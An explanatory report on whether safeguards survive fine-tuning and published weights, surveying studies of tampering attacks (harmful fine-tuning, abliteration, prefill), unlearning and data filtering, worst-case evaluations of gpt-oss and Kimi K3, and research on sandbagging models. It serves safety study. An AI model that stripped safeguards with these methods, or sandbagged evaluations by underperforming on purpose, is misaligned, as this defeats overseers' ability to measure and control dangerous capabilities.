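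No provider can extend that claim to all the models its customers might create. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are about 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible datasets of just ten 100-token examples. Only a proof could cover them all, and the existing theorems don't limit how often the finished model gives harmful answers. Hu and colleagues prove that their score approximates the effect of leaving out one example when training steps are small. Zhang and colleagues prove, under assumptions about the shape of the loss, that repair training converges at a rate that doesn't depend on the model's size.

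Combining defenses should stop more attacks, but their failures aren't independent, so a provider can't multiply their failure rates to get the combined rate. A backdoor that passes the safety test also avoids GradShield's scoring. Li and colleagues found that defenses designed for one stage of fine-tuning rarely worked against attacks from another stage.

The provider controls which fine-tuning jobs it accepts and which models it keeps running. It can also restrict fine-tuning to customers it knows or limit the number of training passes. OpenAI is going further by winding down its fine-tuning platform, but existing fine-tuned models will stay available until it retires their base models. OpenAI could audit each of these fine-tuned models because there is a finite number of them, but no provider can audit every dataset a customer might upload.

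## Do any safeguards survive once the weights are public?

A company that runs a fine-tuning service can refuse a job, test the result and shut down the tuned model, but it has none of these powers over a model whose weights it has published. Any remaining protection has to be in the weights themselves, and anyone who downloads them can change them. No method of training refusals into a model has yet withstood thorough outside testing. Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data has worked better, but the evidence comes mainly from its developers' own tests, on fairly weak models.

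### What a developer loses by publishing

Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that the developer loses its filters and the power to recall copies, and can no longer spot patterns of abuse or trace a harmful use to its source. They work at Concordia AI, an AI safety organization, and Z.AI, which develops the GLM series of models and publishes their weights.

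A hosted service can add hidden marks that identify text or images as AI-generated, but someone with the weights can run the model without adding them. A host can also fix a flaw for every customer at once, but a fix to an open-weight model reaches only the people who install it.

Tampering also only has to succeed once. After one person has stripped out a model's safeguards and uploaded the result, anyone can download it. An auditor therefore can't assume that unskilled users are limited to the changes they could make themselves. Hardware does limit them, since running and fine-tuning the largest models takes a lot of computing power and expertise. Tse and colleagues conclude that the risk from those models is concentrated among well-resourced actors. But a company with the hardware can run a stripped model and sell access to it.

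### Fine-tuning and abliteration

Someone with the weights can fine-tune away a model's refusals, as a customer of a fine-tuning service might, but no provider screens the data or repairs the model afterwards. Fine-tuning methods such as LoRA need less hardware because they train a small add-on and leave the original weights unchanged.

*Abliteration* suppresses a model's refusals by editing its weights, without any training. In 2024, Andrew Arditi and colleagues found that a small part of a model's internal activity could determine whether it refused a request. Abliteration removes that part's influence and leaves most of the model's knowledge and skills in place.

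Neither technique has to teach the model anything dangerous, because safety training leaves the model's earlier knowledge in the weights.

### Twenty-one models under nine attacks

Developers of defenses have usually chosen their own attacks, measures and models, which makes their results hard to compare. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) ran the same tests on 21 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with 0.6 to 8 billion weights each. Five were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other researchers had hardened against attack.

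The benchmark has nine types of attack. Two fine-tune the model on harmless data, as an honest user might. Six fine-tune it on various forms of harmful data, such as data in other languages or with a hidden trigger. The last disturbs the model's internal representations while the model runs, without changing the weights.

An attack can fail with one learning rate and succeed with another, so a defense tested against a single setting may look much stronger than it is. Hossain and colleagues therefore ran 40 trials of each attack on each model, with software choosing the settings for each new trial, for 7,560 trials in all. They scored every tampered model in two ways. Harmfulness, H, runs from 0 to 1 and depends on whether the answers to harmful requests comply, and on how specific and convincing they are. Ability, A, is the share of correct answers to 560 difficult questions on general knowledge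 and reasoning. For each model and attack, they reported

the highest H(t) over all trials t with A(t) ≥ 0.9 × A(original)

so a trial counted only if the model kept at least 90% of its original ability score.

For every model, at least one attack raised the harmfulness score above 0.74. The undefended models with 7 or 8 billion weights reached 0.86 to 0.90. The scores measure how harmful the answers are, so 0.74 doesn't mean that a model complied with 74% of requests. The average score across the 21 models was between 0.76 and 0.84 for each of the six kinds of harmful fine-tuning. The most effective kind, which combines harmful fine-tuning with a known style of jailbreak, produced the highest score on 14 models.

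The ability rule matters because an attack can make a model comply with harmful requests but damage it too much to be useful. When Hossain and colleagues dropped the rule and looked only for the highest harmfulness, full fine-tuning cut Qwen3-8B's ability score from 59% to 18%. A model in that state may still write confident, specific instructions that score high on harmfulness even if they are wrong, so counting it would exaggerate the danger. Loosening the limit on lost ability from 10% to 20% raised harmfulness further, especially for two of the smaller Qwen models.

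The rule compares each model with its own untampered version, so it misses any ability lost to the defense itself. A defense called TAR lowered the worst score for Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 0.88 to 0.76, the clearest improvement among the five hardened versions. But even before any attack, the TAR model answered only about 18% of the ability questions correctly, compared with about 45% for the original, so a developer could hardly release it as a useful product. Some of the drop came from ignoring the required answer format, but most came from wrong answers.

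Ordinary post-training had no consistent effect on resistance to attack. Post-trained Qwen3 models were usually slightly less harmful under attack than their base models, while the Llama 3 chat models were slightly more harmful than theirs. The Llama chat models refused about as often as their base models but wrote better answers to harmful requests.

Most open-weight models that businesses use have more than 8 billion weights, and there is less evidence about models of that size. Hossain and colleagues ran 30 trials of harmful LoRA fine-tuning with just 64 examples on two larger models. Qwen3-32B reached 0.86 and Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 0.93, both higher than the 8-billion-weight models in the same families. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but these results give no sign that size protects a model.

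The team also applied seven published defenses to three models. Four of the defenses left average harmfulness under malicious attack within 0.04 of the undefended level on both models trained to follow instructions. Two others reduced the Llama models' capability to 7–9% but still left harmfulness at 0.70 or more.

Some defenses worked against a much weaker attack, with at most 64 training steps and 2% harmful data. With carefully chosen settings, a defense called Booster reduced Qwen3-8B's harmfulness after this attack from 0.56 to 0.07. That could protect a business whose training data accidentally contains a few harmful examples. Against full-strength LoRA fine-tuning, the same approach left harmfulness at 0.82 or higher.

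### Training a model to keep refusing

Defenses for open-weight models broadly try either to make refusals hard to remove or to leave the model with no dangerous knowledge to reveal. TAR takes the first approach. Its training repeatedly simulates an attacker who fine-tunes the model, then adjusts the original weights so that the attacked copy would still refuse. SEAM also takes this approach, linking harmful and harmless skills so that fine-tuning for harm also ruins the model's general ability.

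Simulating a long attack before every adjustment is expensive, so developers have tended to simulate short ones. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) introduces PATCHER, which simulates a longer attack and reuses the result many times. If the attack moves the weights from θ to θ + δ, PATCHER then trains the model to reduce

α × L(θ + δ) + (1 − α) × L(θ)

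where L is the loss on safe answers (lower means the model is likelier to give them), and α sets how much weight the attacked copy gets. The method keeps the same δ for a number of training steps before it simulates a new attack.

The table shows how often one set of harmful requests succeeded after attackers fine-tuned a defended model on each of three harmful datasets.

| Training before the attack | Dataset A | Dataset B | Dataset C |
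|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary supervised training | 56.0% | 70.4% | 76.1% |
| TAR | 91.2% | 92.1% | 97.0% |
| PATCHER | 18.2% | 37.1% | 71.4% |

PATCHER's headline result, an attack success rate 67.5% lower than the next-best method's, comes from dataset A. On dataset C, the rate is only 6% lower. Across the three datasets and three sets of test requests, attacks still succeeded 16% to 71% of the time. The main tests also used a model with only 1.5 billion weights.

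TAR was designed to resist fine-tuning, but it did worse in this test than ordinary training. Defenses in this field often do worse in later tests than in their developers' own. Casper and colleagues report that papers introducing defenses often claim resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, but that the best result they know of from outside testers is several hundred training steps. Part of the gap may come from the units, because a training step usually processes several examples. At 16 examples a step, 10,000 examples would take only 625 steps. A larger part probably comes from the choice of attack, since outside testers have no reason to keep to the settings a defense was built for.

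An attacker may also avoid fine-tuning. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) tested TAR and SEAM against abliteration and prefill. Attack success rates that had mostly been below 10% rose to between 16% and 96%, depending on the model and the test. On Llama-3.1-8B, abliteration raised the success rate against SEAM from 2% to 73% on one set of harmful requests and from 0% to 96% on another. TAR held up better on the first set, where the rate against it rose from 5% to 26%.

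Those figures allow the attacker many attempts. Kuo and colleagues made up to 96 edited versions of the 8-billion-weight model and counted a request as successful if any of them answered it harmfully. One version chosen at random succeeded on only 4% of the first set of requests against SEAM, but the version that did best on a separate trial set succeeded on 58%. Counting a success by any version is reasonable for an open-weight model, because attackers can try as many versions as they like on their own computers and no provider will suspend them.

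Kuo and colleagues then added simulated abliteration to the defensive training, which reduced the success rates of the two attacks and their combination by 10% to 20%. This partly protects against two known attacks, but a defense against one kind of tampering doesn't necessarily work against another. Proud and Fram (2026), in *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, found the reverse weakness. They trained three models to withstand abliteration, and the models still refused at least 89% of the time under that attack, but eight steps of harmful fine-tuning removed most of the refusals from all three.

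### Deleting a skill after training

If refusals are too easy to remove, a developer could try to delete the dangerous knowledge itself, which researchers call *unlearning*. This would be convenient because developers usually discover a model's dangerous skills only after training it. Proud and Fram, who work at the AI company Reflection, tested whether existing methods can do this. They used harmless substitutes for dangerous abilities, such as geography, facts about film directors and programming in Perl, in models with up to 8 billion weights.

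They required the loss of other skills to stay below a limit ε, and they also required

the highest M(f, a) over all question formats f and all attacks a within a budget ≤ τ

Here M is how well the edited model performs the deleted skill, and τ is the highest M the developer will tolerate. This is a version of the audit's worst case, W(C), with a cap on the attacker's effort. None of the methods met all the requirements.

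Changing the question format sometimes revealed that a model still had the knowledge it was trained to hide. Two models trained to hide geography refused all 159 direct questions. But when Proud and Fram had a weaker model propose answers and asked the edited models to judge each one with a yes or no, the edited models picked the true answer 90.8% of the time when it was on the list. The unedited model did so 96.2% of the time. An attacker would have gained little from this test, since the weaker model's most frequent answer was right slightly more often than the edited models' picks across all the questions. But the test shows that a refusal is weak evidence that a model has forgotten something.

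Perl was hard to delete without damaging other languages. In one run that edited every layer of the network, the share of Perl problems the model solved fell slowly at first and then dropped from 45.5% to 11.4% in six training steps, which left little chance to stop at the right moment. In another experiment, Proud and Fram tried to stop each of five such runs before it damaged the model's skill in Bash, a related language. Three runs damaged Bash before reaching the target for Perl. When the team added Bash to the skills the training was meant to protect, all five new runs damaged Bash before reaching the Perl target.

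Editing a single layer did less damage. All five runs weakened the model's Perl skills and kept its other measured skills within the limits, but training on eight examples then restored at least half of the lost performance in every case. Proud and Fram conclude that a developer can't rely on this kind of deletion alone to argue that a release is safe.

Developers often train at 32-bit precision and release weights at 16 bits, and the rounding can erase very small changes. In early runs with two deletion methods, the deletion's effect was 2.3 to 7.2 times smaller in the 16-bit copies than in the 32-bit ones. A developer who tested only the 32-bit version would have overestimated how well the deletion worked in the released model. Rounding can also erase an attacker's changes. It removed 82% of the performance recovered by the gentlest attack, but almost none of what stronger attacks recovered.

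### Never teaching the knowledge

A developer can also keep dangerous material out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this for biology that could contribute to weapons. Their filter first searched every document for a list of specialist terms. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, about 92% of the main training data, were kept without further checks. A small language model trained on examples labelled by experts could then read each remaining document and decide whether to keep it. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used in training.

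The team trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights. The strictest version skipped the second check and removed every flagged document, or 8.4% of the main training data. Another used the second check during the last stage of training, which let some harmless biology back in. Neither version did noticeably worse on general tests.

O'Brien and colleagues measured what the models knew with a public multiple-choice test of biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. A model could do well on this test without knowing the biology, since always choosing the longest answer scored 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. They therefore removed the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and also ran a version in which the model never saw the options side by side.

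They then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on 24,453 scientific documents about the filtered topics. The filtered models resisted substantially throughout the attack, which ran for about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. O'Brien and colleagues reported that this resistance was more than ten times that of the best defenses applied after training. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text didn't restore the knowledge, although it quickly undid the defenses the team had added to an unfiltered model for comparison.

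Running ten thousand training steps doesn't take much money or time. The attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, and O'Brien and colleagues say someone able to run 100 steps could almost certainly run thousands more. They think good training data may be harder to get. The harmless documents and questions they used had cost their creators over $200,000, and dangerous material would probably take more expertise to assemble. Nobody has measured how much of it an attacker would need.

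Filtering also can't stop a model from using information it is given. The filtered models did well on questions about the topics removed from their training data when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. An agent with a search tool could find such passages itself. Adding a defense that disrupts the model's processing of harmful topics blocked the use of supplied passages, but no combination of defenses withstood fine-tuning and supplied passages together. A person with the same search tool could read the passages directly, so the model may add little in these cases. But experts search more effectively than novices, and Casper and colleagues know of no test of whether a large model without the background knowledge also searches less effectively.

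Filtering also has not reliably made models resistant to producing toxic text or complying with harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works better against harms that depend on knowledge than against those that depend on a model's tendencies. Precise scientific facts come from a small share of documents, so removing those documents removes the facts, but a model needs no rare facts to be abusive or obedient. Hacking is a harder case because attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge, and Casper and colleagues list it as an open question.

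OpenAI also filtered the training data of gpt-oss, its open-weight model, but its study of malicious fine-tuning, which the next section covers, found the filtering ineffective, according to Casper and colleagues. They suspect that results depend on the details of the filter, but developers seldom publish how much data they removed or how they chose it, so outsiders can't tell what went wrong. The scale of the models may matter too. The *Deep Ignorance* models were deliberately small, had no training as chat assistants and scored only about 50% on the original biology test even without filtering. A much more capable model might infer some of the missing facts from the harmless science in its training data.

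The 10,000-step result also comes from the method's own developers, and TamperBench tested only refusal-based defenses. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that their attacks give only a lower bound on the worst case and that other attacks would probably do better. There is also a theoretical limit. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026), covered later, contains a proof about whether removing information can guarantee resistance at all.

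### Modified models in circulation

Most people who want a model without safeguards can download one that someone else has modified. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the hosting site Hugging Face had more than 6,500 models with tags such as "abliterated" or "uncensored". The site prohibits models designed to break into systems or write malicious code, but removing a model's refusals doesn't prove that it was designed for either. In early October the site took down a version of Z.AI's GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for cyberattacks. Another stripped version by the same uploader stayed up, behind a page of conditions that users must accept.

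Companies have begun to sell modified models too. The startup Abliteration released one based on GLM-5.3 at the end of August, within about a month of the original's release, according to 商傳媒's *AI安全擔憂之際 Abliteration反其道推「不說不」模型* (2026). The company markets it for security testing and other work that mainstream models refuse, and says it kept the original's reasoning and programming skills. It still blocks sexual content involving children and text about self-harm. The US government's voluntary pre-release checks, introduced that August, don't apply to open-weight models.

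The number of stripped models is a poor measure of how dangerous they are, because modification can damage a model. In an extreme case from TamperBench, Qwen3-8B lost most of its ability score under unrestricted fine-tuning. Proud and Fram's results are more ambiguous. After abliteration, five models with an experimental defense answered 0% to 46% of questions about film directors correctly, while models without the defense answered 57% to 61%. The lower scores could mean that the defense was still working or that the editing had damaged the models, and the experiment couldn't distinguish between the two. Uploaders' own figures don't settle the matter either. The uploader of the GLM-5.3 versions reports that a stripped copy refuses just 7.5% of harmful requests, but this measures how often it answers, not how good its answers are.

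There is better evidence for GLM-5.3 itself. Stokel-Walker reports that when Anthropic tested the model in September, it wrote working exploits for known browser vulnerabilities in 12% of attempts. In separate tests, a version with its safety restrictions removed complied with every harmful request. These results don't show how well that version writes exploits, but they make it hard to argue that only small, weak models lose their safeguards.

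People who study or build these tools disagree about hosting them. Alan Woodward, a security researcher at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals could strip a model themselves but thinks mass distribution makes matters worse. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote a program for removing refusals, says it merely turns a model into "an answering machine". Arditi, whose research made abliteration possible, told Stokel-Walker that he felt torn. Weidmann is right that many users have harmless reasons, including security professionals whose work a cautious model refuses to help with. But for a worst-case audit, most users' purposes matter less than what the least scrupulous user can do.

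### The case for publishing weights

Much of what outsiders know about the safety of language models comes from models with open weights. Angell and colleagues used them to study repeated sampling, Larsen to study unstable refusals, and Kadadekar to study compression. Every experiment in *TamperBench* used them too. Researchers who study a model's internal workings need direct access to its weights. Tse and colleagues add that open weights let outside experts check a developer's claims and test a model with the same tools an attacker would use.

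Open weights also benefit users. A hospital can run an open-weight model on its own computers without sending patient records to another company. Speakers of a language that commercial developers neglect can adapt a model to it. Security teams can use such a model to look for flaws in their own software without depending on a provider that might refuse the request or withdraw the service.

Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, argues that restricting open models could reduce safety. Most countries lack the hardware to train an advanced model. By one count he cites, only 39 countries host public cloud data centers, and only 30 of those have the graphics processors that AI requires. If governments restrict open models and offer no supervised alternative, he expects people to turn to informal channels, foreign cloud services and providers outside Western regulation, where auditors can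 see even less. He cites as evidence a network that smuggled at least $160 million of restricted AI chips, and a survey in which 69% of organizations knew or suspected that employees were using prohibited AI tools.

These examples show that people evade restrictions, not that restrictions increase total misuse. Smuggling chips is also different from copying a file. Once weights are public, copying them is almost free, but unpublished weights can't spread unless someone steals them.

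Gomes also objects that fine-tuning can remove safeguards from closed models, so restricting downloads does not fix the underlying weakness. The attack does work on closed models, but their provider can withdraw the altered version and search its records for other customers who did the same thing. Gomes proposes keeping weights open, building controls into the hardware that runs them, and adding international oversight. He acknowledges that older chips without such controls would remain in use.

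The risk that a release adds also depends on what people can already download. Publishing a model no more capable than existing open ones adds little risk, even if its safeguards are weak. The first open model with some dangerous ability adds much more, and none of the defenses tested so far would reliably keep that ability from someone willing to modify the model. Tse and colleagues therefore limit their framework to models near the frontier.

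For those models, they want developers to set stricter limits on dangerous capabilities before an open release than before a hosted one, because a host's monitoring and access controls can reduce the risk. A developer that is unsure can also keep the model closed and publish the weights later.

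## Can altering a model's weights show how bad the worst case is?

Che and colleagues propose that developers who worry about prompt attacks test their models with something stronger, such as fine-tuning. Engineers do the same when they check whether a floor will hold 50 people by loading it with the weight of 100 or 150, which leaves a margin for error. If even the stronger attack doesn't bring out a dangerous skill, a prompt that nobody has thought of yet probably won't either.

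Tampering is itself a threat with open-weight models, which is reason enough to test for it. Yet Che and colleagues note that Meta's published accounts of its safety testing for Llama 2 and Llama 3 don't mention tampering. With closed models, tampering tests are useful only if resistance to tampering helps predict resistance to unseen prompts.

### Eleven attacks on 65 models

Che and colleagues used eight unlearning methods to remove knowledge of hazardous biology from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They saved eight versions at intervals during each method's training and added one published by other researchers, for a total of 65 models. They measured each model's remaining knowledge with multiple-choice questions, on which random guessing scores 0.25.

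Five of their attacks changed only the prompt. The other six tampered with the model. Two of these disturbed its internal activations, one deleted some of its weights, and one fine-tuned it on harmless encyclopedia text. The last two fine-tuned it on biology papers, one through a small add-on and the other by changing all the weights. Each attack had to work for every question at once, so it couldn't succeed by giving the model one particular answer.

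The table shows the share of hazardous-biology questions that the original model and the best version from each of four methods answered correctly. The last column gives a score for general conversation from 0 to 1.

| Model | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| Representation rerouting | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.66 | 0.76 |
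| ELM | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| RMU | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.68 |
| TAR | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.12 |

Representation rerouting lowered the model's score from 0.70 to 0.26, about what guessing would give. The best prompt attack recovered only 2 points, so a tester who used only prompts would have concluded that the knowledge was gone. The best tampering attack brought the score back to 0.66, recovering 40 of the 44 points lost.

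By the usual measure, this was the most successful of the eight methods. The measure subtracts the loss of general ability from the loss of hazardous knowledge and divides by the largest loss possible:

(0.44 − 0.01) / (0.70 − 0.25) ≈ 0.96

TAR withstood tampering much better but scored 0.09, because the model could barely hold a conversation. Hossain and colleagues found the same weakness in TAR when they compared defenses in *TamperBench*.

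The fine-tuning attacks used at most 16 training steps and 128 examples. They recovered more than 30 points against every unlearning method that left the model useful, and a single step recovered more than 25 points against six of the eight methods. This is far too little training to teach a model biology. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models, which had not been trained on the material, resisted fine-tuning for about 10,000 steps. Unlearning had evidently hidden most of the knowledge but left it in the weights.

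### From tampering to unseen prompts

To see how the attacks were related, Che and colleagues made a table of the points each of the 11 attacks recovered on each of the 65 models. They then applied principal component analysis, which looks for a few underlying patterns that reproduce most of the variation in a table. Three patterns accounted for 89% of the variation, compared with the roughly 27% expected if the attacks had been unrelated and equally variable. A model's weakness to one attack is therefore a useful guide to its weakness to others, although 64 of the models are snapshots from only eight methods and resemble one another more than 65 separate models would.

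Models that regained more knowledge under the milder forms of tampering (disturbing activations, deleting weights or fine-tuning on harmless text) also tended to be more vulnerable to prompt attacks. But adding tampering results improved predictions only modestly over prompt results alone. The team predicted how well the worst prompt attack would work from the results of four other attacks. The correlation between prediction and result was 0.77 when all four were prompt attacks and 0.83 when they could include tampering.

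Fine-tuning on biology papers usually overshot instead. The better of the two versions matched or beat the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models. AISI then supplied confidential prompt attacks that most of the team couldn't see. Fine-tuning matched or beat those on 60 of the 65, and the correlations were weaker.

Che and colleagues repeated the experiment with nine ready-made versions of the same Llama model, eight trained to refuse harmful requests and one trained to comply with them. Fine-tuning again tended to draw out more harmful behavior than prompts did. Three patterns accounted for 96% of the variation this time, but this is weaker evidence because there were only nine models. The team found no reliable correlation between the tampering attacks and its own five prompt attacks.

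These results support a rule of thumb, and it is easy to mistake the rule for a guarantee. Unlike loads on a floor, attacks have no single scale of severity. Let C be the permitted configurations and C⁺ the larger set that also includes every modified version of the model. Then

W(C) ≤ W(C⁺) and (worst tampering result found) ≤ W(C⁺)

These two statements don't imply that the tampering result is above W(C). An upper bound on W(C⁺) would also limit what prompts can do, but a tester who tries six kinds of tampering gets only a lower bound on W(C⁺). The first row of the table gives a small example, in which the best prompt scored 0.75 on the original model and the best tampering scored 0.71. AISI's attacks beat fine-tuning on five models, and a developer with one new model can't tell whether the same would happen there. Che and colleagues also acknowledge that all their models descend from one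 8-billion-weight Llama.

Overestimating the worst case is also a problem. If the model with representation rerouting were a hosted product, its developer would have a score of 0.66 for an attack that customers can't carry out and 0.28 for the best attack they can. Acting on the higher number is sensible for biological weapons but might be wasteful for milder harms. A high score after tampering is stronger evidence of risk than a low score is of safety, because a high score shows that the model still has the knowledge, which some future prompt could elicit.

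### OpenAI attacks its own model

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous a skilled attacker could make it. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) call the method malicious fine-tuning in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They imagined an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget of several million dollars who couldn't build such a model from scratch. They used OpenAI's own reinforcement learning methods, which were probably better than those most real attackers had.

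They first trained the larger version, gpt-oss-120b, to stop refusing unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly 0%, and it kept its general abilities. They then trained it to be as capable as possible at biology using a web browser and at hacking using a command line.

OpenAI's safety framework sets a threshold called "High", which in biology means giving novices meaningful help toward creating known threats. OpenAI had already judged its closed model o3 to be below that threshold, so Wallace and colleagues compared their altered gpt-oss with o3. In biology, the altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of four internal tests and did worse on the other three. It did about as well as o3 on external tests run with SecureBio, a nonprofit. In hacking, it scored below o3 on every test, and neither model got through a simulated network without hints.

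The hacking score hardly moved, plausibly because the released model had never refused those tasks, so removing refusals gained nothing. Most failures came from poor time management and clumsy use of tools. Retrying would help an attacker somewhat, but the team extrapolates that solving 75% of the professional-level challenges would take 367 attempts per challenge.

The altered gpt-oss was generally slightly more capable in biology than other open models. On the external tests, it scored about 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1 with browsing. Wallace and colleagues concluded that a release might add a little biological risk but wouldn't go far beyond what was already available. They say this contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

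The comparison with rival open models overstates how far gpt-oss went beyond them, because nobody fine-tuned those models and their scores are therefore too low. That error is on the cautious side. The comparison with o3 understates gpt-oss's capabilities if the team failed to get the most out of the model. They say this might have happened because they used small training sets and simple scaffolds, and did no further training on the documents they had filtered out.

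The study also provides evidence about data filtering. OpenAI had used about half as much of several biology datasets for gpt-oss as for an earlier model, o4-mini. After the same training to stop refusing, the two models did about equally well in biology. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the results of O'Brien and colleagues, who removed data entirely, a much stronger measure than halving it.

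METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method and made 17 recommendations. OpenAI says it adopted nine. METR judged that OpenAI had carried out five of the six most urgent ones and only partly addressed the sixth, a request for clear criteria for "High". OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds for biology and chemistry in advance, but it didn't reveal them. Outsiders can therefore check that gpt-oss scored below o3, but not how close either model came to those thresholds. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI limited the review to changes it could make within 14 business days.

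As far as Casper and colleagues know, gpt-oss is the only frontier open-weight model whose developer has reported a test of this kind before release. Tse and colleagues want such testing to be a necessary step for every release of a frontier open-weight model.

### Testing with the safeguards off

Refusals can make a capable model look incapable. On an OpenAI test covering the stages of creating a biological threat, the released gpt-oss scored about 0% because it always refused. After fine-tuning, it scored above 20%, OpenAI's approximate figure for human experts. Evaluators therefore often test a *helpful-only* version, which the developer has trained to comply with every request. For biology, Wallace and colleagues used a helpful-only o3 to approximate what an attacker might get through jailbreaks or by splitting a harmful request into innocent parts. For hacking, they used the ordinary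 o3, which refused only 0.7% of the time.

Such a test measures what the model could do if every safeguard failed. For a hosted model, the risk also depends on how often the safeguards fail, so the developer needs separate evidence on that.

Governments also test this way. In July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 as a hosted service and announced that it would publish the weights by July 27. AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested the model's hacking skills and reported the results on July 23 in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They switched off the filters and other system-level safeguards around the closed US models they also tested. They left Kimi K3's own safeguards on, and these didn't stop it from attempting the attacks.

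| Test | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model in June | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing exploits for known browser flaws, overall score | 32% | 24% | 76% |
| Flaws exploited to run any code the attacker chooses | 0 of 41 | not stated | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in a 32-step network attack | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |
| Complete network attacks | 1 of 10 | not stated | 6 and 7 of 10 for the best two |

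The US figure in the first row comes from Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*.

A human expert would need about 20 hours for the simulated network attack. Kimi K3 completed it once in ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that the model can attack small, weakly defended business networks by itself if someone directs it to and gives it initial access. A real network would usually be harder to attack, because the simulated one had a route deliberately built into it, no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. With only ten attempts, the true completion rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%.

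The agencies call the results preliminary, and they based their estimate of Kimi K3's overall hacking ability on the browser test alone. They don't report fine-tuning the model, so their scores are a lower bound on what someone could get from the published weights, as are OpenAI's scores for the rival open models.

The table ranks the models by ability, and a ranking by risk could differ. The testers removed safeguards that customers of the US models still face, so someone who wants help with an attack might get more of it from a weaker model that doesn't refuse.

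### Later attackers and a moving standard

A developer tests its model once, but people can keep modifying published weights for years. Developers of defenses usually test them with a simulated attack that stops after a fixed amount of training. In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) continued the attack for three passes through the harmful data, against six defenses on four open-weight models. In all 72 runs with a defense, the model ended up more harmful than it was at release. On Llama-3.1 at the highest learning rate, the defended models finished almost as harmful as the undefended one.

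Attackers may also have more money or better data than the test assumed. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model heavily for its own research and then publishes the result, which OpenAI's study didn't cover. Better scaffolds will appear too.

Most research on tampering has focused on fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues list other changes that can weaken safeguards, including merging two models, deleting weights and training a second model on the first one's answers. They say nobody yet knows which combinations a thorough test needs to include. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for analyzing open models under malicious fine-tuning but describes rigorously estimating the worst case as an unsolved problem.

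Comparing a new model with existing ones has a different problem, because each release changes the baseline. Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 by 8 points on the browser test, and the next open model's gain will look modest because it will be measured against Kimi K3. Five more gains of 8 points would bring open models to 72%, close to the July average for the leading US models, even though no single release had added much. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and recommend considering absolute risk as well.

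Moonshot has adopted a relative standard. In October 2026 it announced a successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, and said it had removed hacking-related material from the training data. According to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026), the company aims not to publish weights that would extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability". If that frontier includes closed models, the limit rises as those models improve. A fixed threshold would avoid this, but outsiders can hold a developer to it only if the developer publishes it.

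### Models that hide what they can do

All these tests assume that the model performs as well as it can. But a model might do worse than it could on a test of dangerous skills, which researchers call *sandbagging*. To study this, they build *password-locked* models, which are trained to do badly unless the prompt contains a certain string. Researchers can measure the model's full ability by adding the string, then check whether another method recovers all of it.

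Fine-tuning on correct answers is the most widely used method, according to *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026), and it needs only a few examples. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested it in a contest between two teams. One team prepared five models, two of which were sandbagging, and the other tried to identify those two. The second team classified one model correctly using prompts, transcripts and readings of internal activations, and two once it could also train the models.

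Training was much better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. After training on a single correct solution to a task, repeated many times, both sandbagging models recovered their full performance on that task. For one of them, this result came from a later analysis because the detectives had run out of time. Some honest models also improved, in one case by 10 percentage points, which looked like hidden ability. The size of a gain is also a poor measure of how much a model was hiding. One sandbagging model gained about 35 points on a task where the password added only 13.

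Two less demanding kinds of training didn't work reliably. Teaching the models not to refuse didn't raise their scores. Training on one task improved performance on another for the model that underperformed on many tasks, but not for the one that underperformed on a single task. An evaluator therefore needs correct solutions to the task being tested, and for the most advanced skills there may be nobody who can write them. Adding random noise to the weights requires no solutions and sometimes improved the sandbagging models' performance, but not consistently enough to identify them.

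Taylor and colleagues caution that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than a model that sandbags for its own reasons. Later experiments support this. In *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) edited the internal activity of 11 password-locked models and recovered 94% to 101% of the hidden performance, about as much as fine-tuning does. An edit derived from school science questions also unlocked hazardous knowledge. But sandbagging needed a different edit depending on whether a prompt, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning had caused it, and an evaluator who suspected a model of sandbagging wouldn't know which it was.

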